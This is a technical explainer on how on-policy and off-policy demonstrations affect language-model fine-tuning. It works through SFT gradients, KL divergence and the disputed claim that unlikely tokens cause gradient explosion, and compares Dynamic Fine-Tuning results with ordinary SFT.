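# Off-policy and on-policy training data in language model fine-tuning, and the link to training instability

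## Fine-tuning data, likelihood and three meanings of instability

A large language model first learns from a huge body of general text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a task or a way of answering. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example pairs a prompt with a response, called a demonstration, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. People write some demonstrations, and other language models generate many more. A good deal of research from 2025 and 2026 holds that the source of the demonstrations matters in itself. According to this research, training on text that the model would rarely have produced is unstable or erodes the model's older abilities, while training on the model's own text does neither.

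### Next-token prediction and the SFT loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate a response, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

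$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_1$ for the first token of the response and $T$ for the number of tokens. This probability is the response's likelihood. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the language model as the policy.

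A product of many numbers below one quickly becomes tiny, so training works with logarithms. The SFT loss for a demonstration, in the form that Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, give it, is a sum of negative log-likelihoods:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\left(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T\right)$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability the model gives to the demonstration's first token, $p_2$ the probability it gives to the second, and so on.

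A token to which the model assigns probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token's contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. The model conditions on the demonstration's earlier tokens at every position, even where it would have generated different ones.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and a gradient step moves the parameters the opposite way:

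$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. At a learning rate of zero, the model does not change. At a large one, as Joshi and colleagues describe, it may learn the new task but also move far enough to damage its earlier abilities. Real runs modify the formula by averaging the gradient over a batch of examples, and common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the step using recent gradients. Many runs also cap the gradient's length, which is called clipping. Because of rescaling and clipping, doubling the gradient's length does not necessarily double the length of the step.

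An example with invented numbers shows what likelihood measures. The prompt is "What is 15% of 80?" A person has answered "8 plus 4 is 12", adding 10% of 80 and 5% of 80. On its own, the model tends to answer "0.15 × 80 = 12". For simplicity, each number, word or symbol counts as one token.

| Human solution | Probability | −log | Model's own solution | Probability | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
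| 8 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| plus | 0.10 | 2.30 | × | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.92 | = | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.00036 | 7.93 | Whole response | 0.46 | 0.77 |

Both answers are correct, but the loss is 7.93 for the human solution and 0.77 for the model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. The human solution has a perplexity of $e^{7.93/5} \approx 4.9$, roughly equivalent to choosing among five equally likely tokens at each position. The model's own solution has a perplexity of about 1.2. Nearly half of the human solution's loss comes from its first token, because the model seldom begins that way. Low likelihood can therefore reflect unfamiliar phrasing as much as unfamiliar mathematics.

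Gaps of this kind occur in real training sets. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions per problem from the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the 28,752 problems that the model solved at least once, the dataset's reference solutions had an average log-probability of −184 under the model, compared with −83 for the model's own correct solutions. Figures of that size look like totals over whole responses, so differences in length, which perplexity corrects for, probably account for part of the gap.

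### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the current version of the model being trained generated the responses. They are off-policy when the responses came from any other source, such as a person, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. By this definition, SFT on demonstrations is off-policy regardless of the quality of the text.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, count training as on-policy only if the policy that sampled the responses is identical to the policy being updated. If a developer samples a thousand responses and uses them for ten successive updates, only the first update is strictly on-policy. The SFT literature uses the term more loosely. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao and colleagues describe correct solutions that they sampled before training began as on-policy data, though they acknowledge that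 a gap opens as the model changes. Under the strict definition, those solutions become off-policy after the first update, even though they remain quite likely under the model.

Off-policy text can still be likely under the model. If the person in the example had happened to write "0.15 × 80 = 12", the demonstration would have been off-policy with a perplexity of 1.2. Much of the dispute is about whether any harm comes from the source of the text or from its low likelihood, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

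The distinction between online and offline training is separate from that between on-policy and off-policy data. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training keeps collecting data from new interaction during the run. Many large reinforcement learning systems are online but somewhat off-policy, because the new responses they train on come from a copy of the model that is a few updates old.

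### Learning from a reward

SFT needs a response to copy, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) needs a way to score one. For the percentage problem, an RL program would sample several answers from the model, check whether each ends in 12, and assign a reward $R$ of one or zero. Each sampled answer is a rollout. Training then raises the expected reward, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

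SFT and RL both use the term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, but SFT applies it to fixed demonstrations with a weight of one, while RL applies it to the model's own samples and weights it by the reward. RL implementations commonly subtract the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, so a worse-than-average answer gets a negative weight and becomes less likely. Ordinary SFT never lowers an answer's probability on purpose. Switching from SFT to RL therefore changes the source of the text, the objective and the density of the feedback at once. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) object to many published comparisons for this reason.

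### Forward and reverse KL

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's whole next-token distribution, where SFT supplies a single correct token. It needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL is not symmetric, so there are two versions. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher, $\pi_S$ for the student and $v$ running over the vocabulary:

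$$\text{Forward KL} = \sum_{v} \pi_T(v) \log \frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)} \qquad\quad \text{Reverse KL} = \sum_{v} \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens and becomes large when the student gives very low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL averages over the student's tokens, so it becomes large in the opposite case, when a token the student often produces is very unlikely under the teacher. Suppose the answer to the percentage problem can open with only three tokens. "0.15" and "8" both lead to a correct solution, and "95" is a mistake. One student concentrates its probability on a single good opening, and the other spreads it more widely.

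| | "0.15" | "8" | "95" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Concentrated student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Spread-out student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The spread-out student is closer to the teacher by forward KL, even though it makes the mistake 30% of the time, while the concentrated student is closer by reverse KL, even though it almost never uses one of the two good openings.

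If the teacher's distribution puts all its probability on the demonstration's token, forward KL reduces to $-\log \pi_S$ of that token, which is the SFT loss. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores each token, often with reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues point out that this pairing is a convention, because when both full distributions are available, either KL direction can be used whether or not the student wrote the text.

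### The claim about unlikely demonstrations

The claim at issue is that fine-tuning a model on demonstrations to which it assigns low probability makes training unstable, and that training it on its own outputs avoids this. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that when the model gives expert text a low probability, the gradient becomes excessively large and optimisation becomes unstable. Zhao and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, attribute high variance, training instability and overfitting to the distance between the source of the demonstrations and the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, say the main harm is that this mismatch can worsen the loss of earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues describe the link between off-policy data and such losses as an emerging narrative, and dispute it.

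### What papers mean by instability

Those statements concern different kinds of damage. Researchers use "instability" to mean gradient spikes and training collapse, the loss of general ability, or results that vary widely with the random seed or the settings. Evidence about one of these is not automatically evidence about the others.

Training collapse is a sudden and lasting fall in reward or accuracy during a run. Zheng and colleagues define its opposite as a run in which performance improves steadily and the model's internal state changes without abrupt shifts. RL systems usually generate text with one program and update the model with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a collapse in a run with this mismatch. A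 Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. An otherwise identical run without the mismatch reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on the held-out problems.

The gradient grew erratic in the failing run, but gradient spikes are an unreliable sign of collapse. When the same researchers trained a smaller model with another RL algorithm, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps before any large spike was visible. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a search-agent run that also deteriorated before its gradients exploded. Between steps 60 and 120, the likelihood of correct responses fell while rewards still rose and gradients stayed level.

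In RL, a damaged model generates its own next batch of training data. SFT lacks this feedback loop, so examples from RL should be applied to it with caution. Training on fixed text can also be unstable. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) cite loss spikes from the pretraining of GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. They also argue that a good final score is a poor measure of how easily a small disturbance could have ruined the run.

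Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning. Researchers measure it by testing the model before and after fine-tuning on tasks outside the training data. Joshi and colleagues, for example, measure the change in average accuracy across nine categories, including coding, general knowledge and the refusal of harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues applied standard SFT on mathematics to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its average mathematics score rose from 18.9 to 21.8, but its average on general benchmarks fell from 45.2 to 37.3. Forgetting can occur without a spike or a collapse, while the training loss declines smoothly. The fact that a method reduces forgetting therefore does not show that large gradients caused the forgetting.

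"Stabilising" SFT can also mean something milder than preventing collapse. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses the word to mean limiting how far the model's output distribution moves at each stage. The method first trains an ordinary SFT model and freezes it, then trains towards a moving target that blends the current model with the frozen one.

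Seed sensitivity is variation between training runs that differ only in the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The run that scored 68.7 failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. General ability in the released checkpoints stayed within a few points of the original models, and they concluded that nothing had been forgotten. They do not report general ability for each of the three seeds, so the weakest run may have lost more.

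This sort of instability predates the argument about off-policy data. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds on each of 13 language-understanding tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 18.2 points on one small inference task and 0.07 on a task about duplicate questions. The model was predicting labels and scores rather than writing responses, so the distinction between off-policy and on-policy data hardly applied.

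The same training setup can collapse in one run and not in another. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports an RL run on a small Gemma 4 model in which loss and gradient spiked, and accuracy and formatting reward ended at zero. A second run with the same model and data seeds did not collapse. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence against the data it used.

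## The theoretical argument that unlikely demonstrations cause oversized updates

Unlikely tokens get the largest updates in SFT, but by a far smaller margin than a widely repeated argument about training instability suggests. In August 2025, Wu and colleagues rewrote the SFT gradient as an RL gradient and found an extra weight equal to one divided by the demonstration's probability. This weight is huge for unlikely text, so they concluded that the updates become huge too. The work was published at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and several later papers treat its conclusion as settled. The algebra is correct, but another factor in the same formula cancels the weight exactly, so the conclusion does not follow.

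### Rewriting SFT as a policy gradient

Take a single prompt $x$ with a single demonstration $y^*$. The SFT gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The first step is to write this as a sum over every possible response $y$. An indicator $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$, which equals one for the demonstration and zero for everything else, removes all the other terms:

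$$= -\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second step multiplies and divides each term by the response's probability under the model:

$$= -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\; \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A sum weighted by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is an average over responses sampled from the model, so the last step is only a change of notation:

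$$= -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\; \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This form of the SFT gradient is the RL gradient with a specific reward and weight, apart from a minus sign because SFT lowers a loss and RL raises a reward. The reward is one for an exact copy of the demonstration and zero for any other response, including a correct answer in different words. Each sample is weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

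Wu and colleagues argue that this inverse-probability weight causes oversized gradients and unstable training, and that it accounts for much of SFT's weakness compared with RL. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), removes the weight by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability.

Other researchers have since reached or reused the same formula. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) derives it for single tokens in pretraining, and *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) treats $1/\pi$ as the implicit reward in SFT. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) refers to the "pathological scaling" that DFT corrects. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim: that valid but unfamiliar expert tokens trigger "gradient explosion", and that this drives the model towards memorisation and forgetting.

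### Why the weight cancels

The human answer to the percentage problem, "8 plus 4 is 12", had a probability of 0.00036 under the model, so its weight in the formula is about 2,800. But the formula averages over the model's own samples, and the model would produce that answer only 0.036% of the time. Multiplying the weight by the probability gives one, which leaves $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the expression the derivation began with. The same happens at any probability, because the second step introduced $1/\pi_\theta$ together with a matching $\pi_\theta$.

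Li, He and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. They write that the sampling probability cancels the factor in expectation, and that the factor does not make the SFT gradient unbounded at the model's output. *InfoSFT* (2026) likewise states that a coefficient of $1/q$ on a sample of probability $q$, averaged over the model's samples, is equivalent to a uniform weight of one on the demonstration.

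Results from real training sets show that the update is far smaller than the weight. *Mind the Gap* reports an average log-probability of −184 for reference solutions to problems the model could solve. This corresponds to an inverse probability of about $10^{80}$, more than 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. An update that contained this factor would have ruined the model at the first step. But when Zhao and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on the full dataset, which included harder problems with even less likely solutions, the model's average mathematics score rose slightly, from 21.67 to 23.23.

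The large variance in the argument belongs to a different procedure. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), a paper about RL with physics simulators, has a small example that fits the case. Suppose the true gradient is $G$, and a program estimates it by drawing samples. With probability $p$ it sees the value $G/p$, and otherwise it sees zero. The average is correct, but the variance is

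$$\frac{G^2}{p} - G^2 = G^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. At $p = 0.001$, the program would see nothing 999 times in a thousand and then a gradient a thousand times too large. An RL program that tried to learn a demonstration by waiting for the model to produce it by chance would have this problem. An SFT program reads the demonstration from a file and computes $G$ directly. Its gradients still vary between batches, because each batch holds different examples, but $1/\pi_\theta$ has no part in that variation.

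The weight also depends on which average we use to write the gradient. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the average over the demonstrations, which makes SFT a policy gradient with a constant weight of one. The paper then criticizes SFT for nearly the opposite fault, giving problems the model has already mastered the same weight as problems it cannot solve. The gradient is the same with either average, but the weight alone does not establish how large an update is, because the update also depends on the size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$.

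### The gradient at the logits

The size of that term depends first on how the loss changes with the model's raw output. Before producing probabilities, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the demonstration's next token is $y$, the loss at that position is

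$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating the first term with respect to $z_y$ gives −1. Differentiating the second with respect to any logit $z_v$ gives $e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is $p_v$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1 \qquad\quad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v \;\text{ for every other token } v$$

A gradient step moves against these derivatives, so it raises the target's logit and lowers the others. The target's derivative lies between −1 and 0 however unlikely the token is. The other derivatives sum to $1 - p_y$, so the absolute values of all the derivatives sum to $2(1 - p_y)$, which is at most 2. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this expression for its measurements.

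| Target probability | Inverse-probability weight | Loss | Size of target-logit gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

When a token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the weight grows 500-fold and the loss tenfold, but the gradient only doubles. Making the token another thousand times less likely barely changes the gradient. A training step depends on the gradient of the loss, not its value. An explosion may sound plausible because the loss has no upper limit.

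Wu and colleagues offer a defence in an appendix that does without sampling. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \frac{1}{\pi_\theta}\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$$

SFT follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which equals $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, whereas DFT follows $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ alone. The argument is that SFT therefore amplifies updates on unlikely tokens by $1/\pi_\theta$, while DFT applies a uniform factor of one. The identity is correct, but $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is also tiny when $\pi_\theta$ is tiny. At the target's logit, the derivative of $p_y$ is $p_y(1 - p_y)$, and dividing by $p_y$ gives $1 - p_y$. For a token with probability 0.001, the SFT gradient is 0.999 and the DFT gradient is 0.000999. SFT's update is a thousand times larger because DFT's is close to zero.

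The argument for gradient explosion in *GFT* also counts the inverse probability twice. Gan and colleagues define a loss in which each token contributes $-\log \pi_\theta$ times a coefficient that they hold constant, so the gradient should be the coefficient times $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The gradient they print has an extra factor of $1/\pi_\theta$. They also report that learning curves became volatile when they removed their cap on the weight. However, that version of the method still trained on groups of good and bad responses and lowered the probability of the worse ones, so it was not ordinary SFT.

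### How far unlikely tokens can still dominate

A weaker form of the claim still holds. The gradient at the target logit has size $1 - p_y$, so it is about a hundred times as large for a token with probability 0.001 as for one with probability 0.99. Li and colleagues reject the claim that the gradient is unbounded, but they agree that SFT corrects the model most strongly where it finds the demonstration least likely. They see this as both useful and risky, because SFT applies the same correction whether the model is uncertain and has something to learn or confidently prefers a different wording that is just as good. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) adds that in subjects the model already knows well, unlikely tokens are often noise, and their gradients can overwhelm those of better tokens.

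These differences add up over a response. In the percentage example, the target-logit gradients for the human solution have sizes 0.98, 0.90, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.10, which total 3.08, while those for the model's own solution total 0.65. The human solution's total is almost five times as large, a much smaller gap than the ratio of nearly 1,300 between the two inverse-probability weights. The fivefold ratio is only a rough guide to the update, because gradients from different positions can reinforce or partly cancel one another in the shared parameters.

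The relative influence of likely and unlikely tokens also depends on how many there are of each. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that positions where the model is uncertain dominate the SFT gradient, because the gap between prediction and target stays large there and almost vanishes where the model is confident. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) claims the opposite, that common, easy tokens dominate the training signal at the expense of rare, hard ones. The logit gradient supports the first view for individual tokens, but easy tokens can still have more influence in total if there are enough of them. For example, a thousand tokens with probability 0.99 have a combined gradient size of 10, slightly more than the 9.99 from ten tokens with probability 0.001. Finding out which group has more influence in a given dataset requires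 measurement.

#### From logits to parameters

Training changes parameters, and a limit on the logit gradient does not by itself limit the parameter gradient. The two are linked by the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that records how much each logit changes with each parameter:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = J^\top (p - e_y)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ is a vector with a one at the target token and zeros elsewhere. If small parameter changes move the logits a lot, $J$ is large and a modest logit gradient can become a large parameter gradient.

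The Jacobian at a given position depends on the parameters and the preceding text, but not on which token comes next. An improbable token therefore cannot enlarge the Jacobian at its own position. It does become part of the context for every later position, so a demonstration in an unfamiliar style could in principle create contexts where the logits are unusually sensitive to the parameters. Off-policy text could then cause large gradients, but through a different mechanism from the one in the inverse-probability argument.

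The best theoretical support for a link at the level of parameters comes from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProFit*. They prove that

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell \rVert \;\geq\; \gamma\,(1 - p_y)$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive lower limit on how weakly the logits can respond to the parameters in any direction. They take this as a guarantee that less likely tokens produce larger parameter gradients. It is a weaker result than that. The inequality sets a minimum that rises as the token becomes less likely, and a likely token in a sensitive context can still have a larger gradient than an unlikely token elsewhere. The minimum also never exceeds $\gamma$, so it gives no reason to expect an explosion.

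The proof also assumes that the parameters can move each logit independently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise notes that a lower limit on the parameter gradient needs an extra assumption about the Jacobian. The proof's assumption can hold when training updates the model's final output matrix. It fails when that matrix is frozen, as it usually is in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices to save resources. The logits then depend on an internal vector with a few thousand entries, too few to move the logits of perhaps 150,000 tokens independently.

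In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a sampled token in RL, the size of the gradient with respect to any layer's activations (the numbers that layer passes on) lies between two multiples of $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. The multiples depend on how much each later layer can shrink or stretch a signal, and these effects compound across layers. If each of 28 layers could scale a signal by anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the two limits, which also contain slightly different constants, would differ by a factor of about 390. The theorem alone therefore allows many exceptions to the pattern that less likely tokens produce larger gradients.

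Yang and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles, using GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. They sorted tokens into four ranges of probability and found that the gradient over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. Updating the model on only the tokens with probability below 0.25 reproduced most of the change from a full update. It also moved the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training on those tokens directly did. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the high-probability tokens that should have become more likely did.

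*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same pattern in another GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model when the training samples were nearly on-policy. With more out-of-date samples, likely tokens dominated instead, because GRPO's clipping rule discarded much of the contribution from unlikely ones.

Both experiments used text that the models had generated themselves, apart from the lag between sampling and updating. The dominance of unlikely tokens is therefore a general property of training on log-probabilities, including on-policy training. Off-policy demonstrations can still make it worse by containing more unlikely tokens. The results show that unlikely tokens contribute a large share of the update, but not that the update as a whole is too large. Lowering the learning rate would shrink the update without changing that share at a given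 step, whereas reweighting the tokens would change the share directly.

### The importance weight in *Mind the Gap*

In September 2025, *Mind the Gap* put forward what looks like the same argument, again with an importance weight and high variance. Its weight is nearly the reverse of the one in the DFT paper. Zhao and colleagues start from the aim of raising the model's expected reward when the only responses available come from another source, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$. Importance sampling, a standard statistical correction, allows for the mismatch:

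$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{sft}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

An importance weight is the updated model's probability of a response divided by the data source's probability of it. A response that the source writes often and the model rarely produces gets a small weight because it is over-represented in the data. If its probability is 0.5 under the source and 0.001 under the model, its weight is 0.002. The DFT paper's formula gives the same response a weight of 1,000.

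| Weight | Average taken over | Model probability 0.5 | Model probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability, $1/\pi_\theta$ | Model's own samples | 2 | 1,000 |
| Classical importance weight, with $\pi_{\text{sft}} = 0.5$ | Demonstrations | 1 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary SFT | Demonstrations | 1 | 1 |

Classical importance weights can cause high variance, but the variance comes from demonstrations to which the model assigns a high probability. Suppose a source writes 100 different solutions equally often, each with probability 0.01. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to one of them and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 99. The likely solution gets a weight of 90 and each of the others about 0.1, so one demonstration holds 90% of the total weight. The effective sample size, a common measure of this problem, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of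 their squares. Here it is about 1.2, so the 100 demonstrations are worth little more than one. The estimate is noisy because it depends on whether that one solution is in the batch, while each of the others contributes almost nothing.

Long responses make the problem worse because the weight of a whole response is a product over its tokens. A ratio of 1.02 at each of 500 tokens gives the response a weight of about 20,000, while a ratio of 0.98 gives it a weight of about 0.00004.

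None of this applies to ordinary SFT, which gives every demonstration a weight of one. It aims to imitate the source rather than estimate the model's own expected reward. The introduction to *Mind the Gap* attributes high variance and instability to SFT in general, but the mathematics supports only the narrower claim in Zhao and colleagues' list of contributions, that the policy gap is the key source of "instability in IS-based optimization" (IS stands for importance sampling).

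Computing the classical weight requires the source's probability of producing each demonstration, which is unknown for text written by people. One substitute is to compare the model with a fixed reference model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes one such method, iw-SFT, which multiplies the loss by $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and clips this ratio to keep it from becoming too large or too small.

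Zhao and colleagues simplify the weight by treating the denominator as approximately one for every token. This leaves the token's own probability under the model, which is the weight that DFT uses. They describe the resulting training as low-variance and unbiased. Calling it low-variance is reasonable because the weight can never exceed one, but the training is unbiased only if the source would have written exactly the same token every time. The two arguments start from nearly opposite weights but lead to the same practical rule, which is to train less on tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

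## Experiments that give unlikely tokens less weight

If unlikely tokens cause the harm, giving them less weight in the loss should produce a better model from the same demonstrations. Several groups have tried this since August 2025 and found that token weights can greatly affect both accuracy and forgetting. But they disagree about which tokens should get less weight, and the best-known method did worse than ordinary SFT on several of the models that other researchers tried it on.

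### Multiplying each token's loss by its probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which weights each token's loss by the token's current probability, changes one line of an SFT program:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\left(\bar{p}_1 \log p_1 + \bar{p}_2 \log p_2 + \cdots + \bar{p}_T \log p_T\right)$$

The bar marks a number that the program treats as a constant when it computes the gradient. Without the bar, training would make every demonstration token with a probability below about 0.37 even less likely, because the derivative of $-p \log p$ with respect to $p$ is $-\log p - 1$, which is positive in that range.

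With the bar, the gradient at the target's logit shrinks from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$:

| Target probability | SFT gradient size | DFT gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

DFT barely changes the gradient from a token the model already expects, halves it for a token with probability 0.5, and almost eliminates it for a token with probability 0.001. In the percentage example, the gradient sizes under SFT add up to almost five times as much for the human solution as for the model's own. Under DFT, they add up to 0.69 for the human solution and 0.47 for the model's, a ratio of about 1.5.

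DFT also has a different optimum from SFT. Suppose that at some position 60% of the demonstrations continue with "so" and 40% with "thus". The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. DFT follows the gradient of the probability itself, so on average it raises $0.6\,p_{\text{so}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{thus}}$, which is largest when "so" has all the probability. DFT therefore sharpens the model's predictions as well as giving unlikely tokens less weight.

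### Large gains on mathematics

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of worked mathematics problems. They used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ for Llama-3.1-8B and 5×10⁻⁵ for the other four. They tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, averaging over 16 sampled answers per question.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
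| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

On some of the harder tests, SFT lowered the models' scores while DFT raised them. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.88 on OlympiadBench before training, 12.63 after SFT and 27.08 after DFT. The same happened on the HumanEval coding test, where SFT on 10,000 highly rated chat responses lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2 to 54.9 and DFT raised it to 67.7.

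Two details suggest that much of the gain came from bringing out mathematical ability the Qwen models already had. First, DFT passed SFT's best score within the first 10 to 20 steps, after at most about 5,000 examples. Second, the evaluation sampled at temperature 1.0, which draws tokens from the model's unmodified probabilities, so small chances of error add up over a long solution. A model with a 0.2% chance of a fatal error at each of 500 tokens completes 37% of its solutions without one, and halving the chance to 0.1% raises that to 61%. A loss that sharpens predictions can therefore produce this sort of improvement without teaching any mathematics.

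The experiments also depart from the theory, because only token-by-token weighting worked. In the derivation, the inverse-probability weight applies to the whole response, so the matching correction would multiply the loss by the probability of the whole response. Wu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the score hardly moved, ending at 15.75, because such probabilities are so small that almost no training signal remains. A version that used the geometric mean of the token probabilities reached 17.21, below plain SFT.

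### New facts, and models outside the original test

A loss that gives less weight to tokens the model finds unlikely should be bad at teaching the model things it doesn't know. Wu and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. The model scored 31.24% before fine-tuning, 36.62% after SFT and 30.14% after DFT. They recommend ordinary SFT for factual knowledge and caution that DFT may also be a bad fit for hard or poorly represented material.

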